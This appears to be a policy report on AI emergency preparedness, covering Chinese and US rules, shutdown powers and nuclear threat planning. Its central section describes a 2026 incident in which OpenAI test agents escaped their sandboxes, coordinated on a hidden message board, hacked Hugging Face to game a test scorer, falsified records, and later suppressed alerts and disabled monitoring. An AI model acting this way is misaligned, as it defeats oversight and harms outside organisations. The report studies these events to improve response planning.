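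China has made AI part of its regular emergency system. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Britain, by contrast, still treats AI as a slow-moving problem in its risk register.

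The list makes AI part of the system but doesn't specify how bad an AI incident might be. A response guide for generative AI services gives more detail. TC260, a national standards committee, drafted the guide in December 2024 and issued it in September 2025. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers cyber attacks that use AI and hidden changes to a model. It recommends automatic, real-time monitoring of users' inputs and the model's outputs.

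The guide follows the four phases in China's Emergency Response Law. A company prepares for incidents and tries to prevent them, watches for early signs, responds when something happens, and then recovers and reviews what it did. This gives companies a more definite procedure than the American proposals do. Officials already use the same phases for floods and epidemics, so they don't have to learn a new system during an AI emergency.

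The four levels grade an incident so that the response is in proportion to it, but they don't describe a worst credible scenario. Zhang and colleagues' own definition of an AI catastrophe begins at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They chose it to match the most severe level in China's disaster relief plan. Like the Australian thresholds, it is a minimum, not an upper limit.

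Chinese AI rules deal mainly with illegal or harmful content and ordinary security failures. A national standard of April 2025 lists 31 risks for companies to check, including discrimination and unfair commercial practices. TC260's separate *AI Safety Governance Framework* covers larger dangers, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it isn't binding.

Zhang and colleagues propose to connect the emergency system to tests of what models can do. A developer would announce which dangerous abilities it tests for, what result would count as a warning, and how it would respond. If tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, for example, the developer might have to tighten security or delay the release. Regulators would make these commitments compulsory. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a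 voluntary version in July 2025. When a model approaches one of its "yellow lines", the developer adds safeguards and oversight. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on developing or releasing the model.

These lines can trigger action before any harm occurs, whereas a severity level applies only once there is an incident. But they strengthen only the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes. Their proposal would do much less for officials responding after a dangerous model had escaped or been used in an attack.

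The same tests could also help a government decide when to write a detailed plan. The EU's code of practice requires developers to define at least one level of ability that no current model has reached, and to estimate when they will reach it. A government could use this estimate to time its detailed plan, much as UNICEF and CARE wait for signs of a particular crisis before writing theirs. A developer whose model crosses a yellow line could also be required to tell the authorities whom to call and how to stop the model.

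All this depends on trustworthy tests, which outsiders often can't check. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyber attacks, but it hasn't published the results.

### What Washington had adopted by December 2026

The closest thing to a public American plan for an AI emergency is the government's plan for cyber attacks, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which dates from 2016. The government published a draft update in December 2024 and took comments on it until February 2025. In late November 2026, Newsweek reported that the United States had drawn up plans for a catastrophic "black"-level attack. The story spread widely, and the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos explained in its version that the plan was the one from 2016.

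The colour comes from a scale for cyber incidents that President Obama introduced in 2016. It runs from 0 (white), for an unconfirmed or trivial incident, to 5 (black). According to Associated Press' *Citing cyber 'revolution,' Obama issues attack response plan* (2016), a cyberattack at level 3 or above triggers a high-level federal response. Level 5 means an "imminent threat" to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives.

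Snyder's *The U.S. Government Has Developed A Plan For A Catastrophic Level 5* quotes Newsweek's outline of who would do what under the draft plan. A special group would coordinate the federal agencies. The FBI would investigate the attackers and try to counter them, the cybersecurity agency CISA would help the victims, and intelligence officials would gather information about the threat.

The plan has a trigger and a division of labour, which the proposals for loss of control mostly lack. It sets no upper limit on severity, so an attack that endangers patients in one city and one that cuts off electricity to the whole country could both be level 5, though the second would require far more help. Much of the plan would still be useful if an AI system caused the damage, but the FBI's part would be harder because there might be no attacker to arrest or threaten.

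Emergency response has not been a main focus of federal AI policy. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out more than 90 actions, including adding AI to the government's procedures for cyber incidents. Edwards (2026), in *White House AI Action Plan*, reviewed the follow-up six months later and found that the main steps concerned government purchases of AI, technical standards, strategies for individual agencies, and a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

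The US government became more active once AI models could find and exploit software flaws much faster than people. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) notes that the order rules out requiring companies to get approval first. The scheme covers models with advanced cyber abilities, which agencies identify with a classified test, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order also set up a clearing house for companies to share and fix software flaws.

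This may give officials a few weeks' warning of a dangerous model, but it is less useful against a model that escapes before its developer has offered it for release. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details of the process were confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge the scheme. If officials have agreed on a worst credible AI scenario, they may have done so in secret, which would leave hospitals and power companies unable to prepare for it.

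In September, Cilluffo and Sellers urged the government to make clear who is accountable for protecting critical infrastructure from autonomous AI (*The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, 2026). Six days later, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). In late November, the White House published *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which describes a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems. Modern systems should make an emergency less damaging, but officials would still need to know who can order a shutdown.

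### Who may order a shutdown, and for how long

The main argument for emergency powers is that a company may refuse to cooperate voluntarily, or may delay while its lawyers consider the request. Some AI incidents could develop faster than people can make decisions. Players in all four runs of the RAND exercise questioned whether the government could shut down dangerous machines on a large scale, since many belong to private companies and some come from abroad.

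Existing US law is poorly suited to AI emergencies. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. It is unclear how far this power covers the modern internet, or whether a runaway AI system with no country behind it would count as a war. Officials might spend the first day of an emergency arguing about whether they were allowed to act.

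A new power would need a trigger, and it is easy to make that trigger too vague. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy assess the risk of AI incidents. As Stix and colleagues quote it, the bill's definition of loss of control includes an AI that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". Such a broad definition is harmless for research, but it would let officials act against almost any AI product they disliked if it were the condition for closing a data centre. Stix and colleagues also worry that officials will "cry wolf" over minor events and that people will then stop taking the danger seriously.

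The fear of abuse has some basis. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet access during mass protests. American emergencies also tend to last. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Hackers might also use shutdown switches built for the government. In two of the RAND runs, players who discussed building such switches into large numbers of machines raised concerns about security and civil rights.

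Congress had a similar argument in 2010, when three senators proposed the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, which would have let the president order emergency measures at critical infrastructure during a major cyber attack. Critics called it an internet "kill switch". The measures had to be the least disruptive feasible and would have lapsed after 30 days unless the president renewed them. A revised version required approval from Congress after 120 days. The senators tried again in 2011 with a version that explicitly denied the president any power to shut down the internet, but neither bill became law. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already limits emergency regulations to 30 days, or seven if Parliament doesn't approve them.

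A law could use Gruetzemacher's classes to limit the scope of a power over AI by requiring a decision at a more senior level for each larger class. Limiting the power's duration is harder, because Gruetzemacher wants officials to keep an AI system contained until they have verified that it is no longer a threat, and nobody can promise to do that in 30 days. A strict deadline could force officials to release the system too early, but an open-ended power could last as long as the emergency over Iran.

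The time limit could instead end containment after a few days unless a court or legislature reviewed the evidence, in private if necessary, and agreed to continue it. Officials who wanted to keep the power would have to justify it, and the owner of a data centre they had closed by mistake would have somewhere to complain.

Reviews of this kind come too late for the most drastic measures, because a blackout could kill people within hours. Gruetzemacher suggests that operators might need standing instructions to shut infrastructure down if they can't reach anyone in charge. This would stop an AI system from protecting itself by cutting the telephone lines. But a false alarm during an ordinary telephone failure could then cut off electricity to millions of people. Standing instructions are therefore safer for a single data centre than for a regional power grid.

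## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and the companies' own plans

OpenAI's staff could have switched off its AI agents in July 2026 without any emergency powers, because the agents were running on computers the company controlled. But nobody at the company knew that the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, until a week after the break-in ended. The incident shows whether a rich and well-staffed developer notices a loss of control, gets the right people involved and stops it, though it did too little lasting damage to be evidence of how well a company would cope with a catastrophe.

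### From the first note to the announcement

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model it never meant to release. Staff turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and confined them to "sandboxes", isolated computers that were supposed to have no direct internet access.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that seemed impossible, and many looked for a way to cheat instead.

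They were meant to work separately, but they found that they could leave notes for each other in a shared service for installing software, and reach the internet through it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and about 700 that joined the attack. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.)

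Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Onset | An agent leaves the first note asking other agents for help |
| Late May | Missed warning | Agents get onto the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | Missed warning | An alert leads responders to the message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
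| 4–7 July | Partial containment | The software service crashes, and staff rebuild it and restart the tests |
| 8 July | Second onset | Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Attack | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Disclosure by the victim | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement |
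| 19 July | Detection and containment | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Notice to the victim | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | Disclosure by OpenAI | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the agents' last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about two and a half days after they first got into Hugging Face's systems. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

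The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. Nothing published suggests losses near $1.4 billion, the threshold that separates a deviation from a bounded loss of control in Stix and colleagues' scheme.

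It's unclear when OpenAI first told a government about the incident. Its dated list of key events doesn't mention doing so, but the list covers technical events, so officials may have heard before the public did.

### The alert that didn't stop the test

OpenAI's best chance to prevent the break-in came two weeks earlier, on 27 June. Responders had traced suspicious activity to the test and knew that agents were using the software service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. OpenAI hasn't explained why the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test.

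When the service crashed a week later, OpenAI treated the problem as a security fault. Staff fixed the flaw they had found, took away the agents' passwords and told the software's maker. They did this competently, but the people leading the response didn't understand that agents had been cooperating across separate tests, although colleagues had seen the message board in May and again in June. The incident looked like an ordinary outage at first, as researchers had warned an AI emergency probably would.

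The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began to stop the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also took control of one of the machines that ran their sandboxes.

Shutting down every version of that family of research models took longer. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family, but it then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. An up-to-date list of where each model was running would have saved some of that time.

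All three of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came at a weekend, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

### What OpenAI had planned for

OpenAI had anticipated this kind of event in its published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 edition, the highest level of cyber ability covers models that can attack well-defended systems when given only a broad goal. The edition also lists OpenAI's own infrastructure as a possible target.

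The framework, however, addresses much greater harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is another minimum with no upper limit. The framework is also mainly a guide to which safeguards a model needs before OpenAI develops it further or releases it, and it gives little help to an engineer who gets an alert on a Sunday.

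Other companies' frameworks have a similar focus. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's safety councils review a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold, so at least some planning starts before an incident.

OpenAI also had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which its reports on the incident don't reproduce. As part of its repairs, the company is now defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. This suggests that the old plan either omitted these points or didn't cover them clearly enough.

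Before the incident, OpenAI already had a monitoring tool, on-call staff, a procedure for security incidents and a board committee overseeing safety. It also had programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version of these programs would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because engineers have improved the programs using what they learned from the incident.

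Hugging Face had to improvise too. It wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could download and run on their own computers. The company now advises others to choose and test such a model before an attack, which takes little effort and doesn't depend on predicting the attacker.

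### What outsiders still can't know

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, and they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

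They are a good independent source on what the agents did. But their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the company detected or responded to the incident, so nearly everything known about its response comes from OpenAI. The missing facts include what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June and what they were supposed to do under the incident plan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

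OpenAI's first account of the agents' motive was at best incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had cheated. The scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. Responders may need weeks to learn why a model is misbehaving, so a plan for the first few days shouldn't depend on knowing the reason.

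### Thirty minutes to justify carrying on

OpenAI has since introduced a trigger for the most severe alerts. Responders must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the on-call staff had apparently needed a reason to stop the test.

If the rule had applied on 19 July and the alert had counted as severe, staff would have paused the test by about 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. The rule might have helped even more on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that the alert was real.

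A pause of this kind is practical because a mistaken one loses only a few hours of research. OpenAI has also accepted much larger disruptions. It paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also paused some internal work on a coming model, Astra, which had reached a critical threshold for cyber attacks.

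A trigger that depends on an alert fails if an agent can block the alert. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Axios's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) adds that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. OpenAI could reduce the danger by adding a second monitor that the agents can't reach and requiring staff to pause a test whenever either monitor stops reporting.

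### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging public nuisance and unfair business practices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI had called the incident unprecedented, but both descriptions can be accurate, since an event that has never happened can still be credible. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting.

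Bonta also said this was one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI had told the state it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which doesn't mean there were 80 cyber attacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This reply has some support, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement.

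The state is seeking a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court order to change how it tests models, or to give up profits, would matter much more. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The case may also affect how candidly companies plan. A company that describes a frightening scenario in writing and then doesn't prepare for it creates evidence for a future lawsuit. Legislators could reduce the temptation to write nothing by requiring companies to write a plan. California's AI law partly does this by requiring large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

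### Rehearsing for the attack or for Congress

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. According to the version republished as Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), they thought the most likely event would be a cyber attack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. It might begin with agents escaping from a test, or with someone misusing a model already available. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months.

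This is close to a worst credible scenario, but the executives were mostly using it to prepare for a public and political revolt. Axios found that the planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies wanted to influence the laws that politicians would consider afterwards.

Suppose AI agents shut down a city's water supply. A plan to limit the harm would settle who stops them, who tells the water company which systems the agents touched, and which engineers can go and help, while a plan for the political reaction would cover who briefs which senators. Briefing senators has some value, because a frightened legislature with no technical advice could pass a bad law. But it won't restore the water any sooner, and companies have an obvious interest in what the law says.

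A company that has only practised explaining a catastrophic attack can therefore truthfully say it has rehearsed one, so outsiders should ask what decisions participants in the rehearsal had to make. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios and that it doesn't treat these as inevitable, but didn't describe what the teams practise. Anthropic declined to comment.

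Companies have taken part in at least one exercise in responding to an incident. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran a four-hour simulation of a security incident with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. HSToday's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that they practised sharing information and working together. CISA published a guide to voluntary information sharing in January 2025.

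### Whom a company must tell, and how fast

The main reporting rules for developers of the most capable models differ in their deadlines and in what they count as an incident.

| Rule | Whom the developer tells | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident |
| SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Law enforcement or another suitable authority | 24 hours |
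| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state government | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
| The EU's code of practice | The EU's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The EU's AI Act itself only requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code, which OpenAI has signed, is a voluntary way to comply. Its five-day deadline seems to fit the July incident best, though it's less clear how the rules apply to a research model that its developer never planned to release.

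An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. SB 53 sets a high threshold, mostly limiting reports to incidents that kill or injure someone or in which a catastrophic risk becomes real. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes such risks as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

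The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Wijk and colleagues examined records and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them. The state could have argued that this falsification met the law's standard.

OpenAI has since asked for stricter rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena, two legal researchers, also use the incident to argue for better information-sharing requirements.

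### Shorter deadlines or better criteria

Extending California's 24-hour deadline to every serious incident would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day.

Starting the clock earlier would have mattered more. If it had started on 27 June, a 24-hour rule would have required a report by 28 June, New York's 72-hour rule by 30 June, the EU's five-day rule by 2 July, and California's 15-day rule by 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. But on 27 June the known activity was inside OpenAI's own network. Staff there didn't think it was serious enough to stop a test, and a company in that position won't think it has anything to report.

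Escalation criteria could solve this by listing events that staff can observe, instead of asking them to judge whether an incident is "serious". The criteria in OpenAI's new protocol include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another organisation's security. Agents had done the first two by the end of May.

Governments would benefit from agreeing on such criteria internationally. California alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, so Australia had reason to want a warning too. Governments could also blame the wrong country for an attack. For five days after Hugging Face's announcement, the public didn't know whose agents had attacked the company. In his post, Schneier imagines the same attack by a Chinese company's model and concludes that it would have been an international crisis.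 In RAND's exercise, players who thought China was responsible wanted to treat the attack as an act of war.

International criteria would have to be stricter than a company's own, because officials would soon stop paying attention if every sandbox escape led to a call between governments. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them all and investigate the worst. A government could ask companies for the log every month, and for an immediate call if a model has entered another organisation's systems or is running where its developer can't switch it off.

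Even with good criteria, the company that sees an incident first may not escalate it. Agents cheat on tests so often that one more case can look routine. The person who gets the alert may not know what another team saw a month earlier, or may lack the authority to stop an expensive test. Reporting an incident also risks bad publicity and lawsuits, while staying quiet usually has no consequences because most incidents lead to no serious harm.

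The victim can't always make up for a developer's failure to report. Hugging Face knew it was under attack but not who was responsible, while OpenAI had the agents' records but didn't know there was a victim. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when they compared stolen passwords. A trusted agency that received technical details from both companies could have made that comparison earlier, but only if OpenAI had reported what its staff saw in June.

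### A one-page plan for the first 72 hours

The plan below is for an AI company that has just received a serious alert. Phone numbers, contracts and technical instructions would go in an appendix. The last column shows which steps would also work if someone had stolen a model or used one to make a weapon, or if a model that many hospitals rely on turned out to be making dangerous mistakes.

| Within | Step | Right in any scenario? |
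|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | The on-call engineer pauses the activity unless the alert is clearly false | No. This suits an internal test, but hospitals need a backup first |
| 1 hour | A named lead takes charge, or a deputy if the lead doesn't answer within 10 minutes | Yes |
| 1 hour | Responders move to phones and accounts outside the company's network | Yes |
| 3 hours | Staff save the records before they wipe or rebuild anything | Yes |
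| 6 hours | The lead asks every safety and security team about related signs in the past three months | Yes |
| 12 hours | Staff list every running copy of the model and cut off its internet access | No. This is for a model that is acting on its own |
| 12 hours | The lead warns any organisation that appears in the records, even if the cause is unclear | Yes |
| 24 hours | The lead calls an agreed government contact, says what is still unknown and sets a time for the next call | Yes |
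| 24 hours | Cloud companies shut down copies that have left the company's control | No. This is for an escaped or stolen model |
| 24 hours | Health authorities learn what a user was trying to make | No. This is for biological misuse |
| 48 hours | A second team takes over, and outside investigators receive the records | Yes |
| 72 hours | The company publishes what it safely can, and someone outside the team that ran the model decides whether to restart it | Yes |

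Eight of the twelve steps apply in every case, and most of them concern who is in charge and who needs to know. The July incident supports the move to separate phones, because the agents obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system and could have read the responders' discussions about how to stop them.

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI did many of these things roughly on time. It warned the victim and told the public within about two days, but it was slow to pause the test and to find every copy of the model. The plan would have been most useful on 27 June, when asking the six-hour question could have led different teams to combine what they had seen.

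In case the model is still loose after 72 hours, the second team should have a plan ready for the following week, including how to replace tired staff and which services to give up. The company should also rehearse paging its responders under bad conditions. One exercise could begin on a Saturday, when the lead is on a long flight and the model has already disabled the monitoring tool.

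## How AI incidents differ from natural disasters

Planners can most easily set an upper limit for a hazard that has struck many times, has a maximum size, and does not change in response to what people do about it. Floods come close to meeting these conditions, but AI incidents mostly do not. The best precedents for setting a limit for AI incidents come from protecting nuclear plants against attackers.

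### Records, ceilings and boundaries

To estimate how high a river can rise, planners start with how high it has risen before. A long record is useful even if the event they are worried about never appears in it. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, and its chance is the same every year, planners can be 95% confident that it happens less than about 3/*n* times a year. (At a yearly rate *r*, the chance of *n* years without the event is *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3.) If 6,000 years of Japanese deposits contain no trace of a tsunami above a certain height, such a wave probably comes less often than once every 2,000 years.

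If no AI incident since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 counts as a catastrophe, those four years only rule out a rate above 0.75 catastrophes a year, or one every 16 months. Even that limit assumes that AI was as dangerous in 2022 as in 2026.

Part of the record is also secret. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a report on protecting model weights, and many of the national security specialists said that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. A limit based on published incidents would therefore be too low, so planners have to rely more on tests of what current models can do.

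Natural hazards also have physical limits. The length of a fault limits the size of the earthquake it can produce, although experts can misjudge that limit, as they did before the Fukushima disaster. An AI incident has no such limit short of everyone's death, but it has practical limits that planners can count, such as the number of machines that run the same software. A health ministry would struggle to estimate how many wrong prescriptions a faulty medical model might cause, but it can find out how many hospitals use the model. It can then lower the limit by having some of those hospitals buy from another supplier.

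Planners have to count the people at risk by the software they depend on instead of where they live. A nuclear planner can draw a circle around a reactor, but in May 2017 WannaCry, ransomware that locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Chatham House, a think tank in London, reports in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that the attack hit over 34% of the trusts that run England's state hospitals. WannaCry exploited a known flaw, so a list of computers that hadn't been updated would have shown who was at risk better than a map.

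### Slow beginnings, fast middles and uncertain ends

People notice an earthquake when it starts, but the Institute for Security and Technology expects a loss of control over AI to emerge gradually. It proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, worrying behaviour appears only in research. By level 3, several incidents in real use follow the same pattern. At level 5, corrections no longer work and people have few ways left to contain the harm, so planners should attach actions to the lower levels.

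An AI incident can build up over weeks and then move faster than people can follow. Earthquakes are also fast, and Japan's bullet trains brake automatically when sensors detect one, but the shaking usually stops within minutes and responders can then catch up. AI agents can keep acting while people are still working out what happened an hour ago. The automatic circuit-breakers that Gruetzemacher recommends therefore matter even more for AI than automatic brakes do for trains.

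The end of an AI incident is harder to see than its beginning. People can see floodwater go down, but they can miss a running copy of a model, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. A plan for AI incidents therefore needs a test for declaring the emergency over, such as having a second team search and find nothing.

### When the cause adapts

If a region has ten equally important substations and can afford to protect five, a storm that damages one at random has a 50% chance of hitting a protected one, but an attacker who has read the plan will choose an unprotected one. If the region keeps its list secret, the attacker has to guess, and the chance returns to 50%.

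Planners can estimate the danger from a storm before they write a plan, but the danger from an attacker depends partly on the plan itself. The same is true of an AI system that works around people's attempts to stop it, as OpenAI's agents did when they got back onto the internet within days of a repair. Planners can treat some other AI incidents more like a flood. For example, a medical model that recommends the wrong dose doesn't find other ways to cause harm when hospitals switch it off.

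### The attackers a nuclear plant must withstand

American nuclear regulators deal with adaptive enemies by describing the attacker instead of the damage. Their "design-basis threat" sets out the type and capabilities of the adversary that a site's security must defeat, and has been in the federal rules since 1979. The version in force in July 2026, eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained people "willing to kill or be killed" who know which equipment to destroy. They may attack in one group or several, by land or water, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. Plants must also withstand vehicle bombs, boat bombs and cyber attacks. The regulator keeps the number of attackers and the size of the bombs secret.

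The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains that there is no theoretical limit to the attacks people can imagine, so staff consider tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for, rather than a worst case. They analysed hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few unusually large ones, to decide how many attackers to assume. Some critics still disputed the number and wanted plants to prepare for about 19 attackers, as many as took part in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission answered that one official report treated those as four separate hijackings, though the FBI treated them as a single act.

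The commission set the limit at the largest adversary that a private security force can reasonably face. Civilian guards can't fire anti-aircraft missiles, so the commission left air attacks to the military and the aviation authorities, and told plants to prepare to limit the damage from a crash. About 820 of the 919 public comments asked it to consider steel barriers against aircraft, but it rejected the idea.

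Critics suspected that the word "reasonably" was a way to let the commission consider cost, which the law forbids when the commission decides how much protection is adequate. The commission denied this. But the critics' concern was valid, because the strength of a plant's guards is no evidence of how strong an attacker will be.

The commission partly made up for this by considering attacks that exceed the limit. It expects guards who meet a stronger force to keep fighting, though gradually less effectively, while police and federal agencies come to help. It regularly reviews the threat with intelligence agencies and can update the secret details without rewriting the rule. A mock enemy force also tests plants at least once every three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

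Security rules can also change for reasons largely unrelated to attackers. The Trump administration wants to build reactors faster and more cheaply, and in June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed new security standards for plants. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) quotes the Union of Concerned Scientists as saying the standards would "dramatically weaken" protection against terrorism.

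An AI company could write a similar description of its own models. Before July 2026, OpenAI might have described agents that can find unknown flaws in software, leave each other messages in any service they share, and try thousands of approaches. Staff could then have checked the test environment against that description and asked a team to attack the environment from the inside.

### Five tiers of attacker

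RAND applied the same idea to the theft of model weights, sorting attackers into five tiers and describing the security needed against each. The definitions below follow *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extended the scheme to the research ideas behind the models.

| Tier | Attacker | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
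| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but more access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a state's support | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, with a state's support | Years | Up to $1 billion |

With these tiers, a company can say that its weights are probably safe from a criminal gang but not from a leading intelligence service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI companies could start on the first three security levels now. The top two would change daily work and might be impossible without government help. The nuclear commission made a similar division when it left missiles to the military. Secure buildings and staff vetting take a long time to arrange, so the researchers advise companies that might need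 them to start planning years ahead.

The tiers are least reliable at the top, where an upper limit would usually go. RAND's experts agreed much less about what tiers 4 and 5 could do than about the lower tiers. The experts' scores also describe a single operation, but attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The most capable states can run more than 100 tier 4 operations a year.

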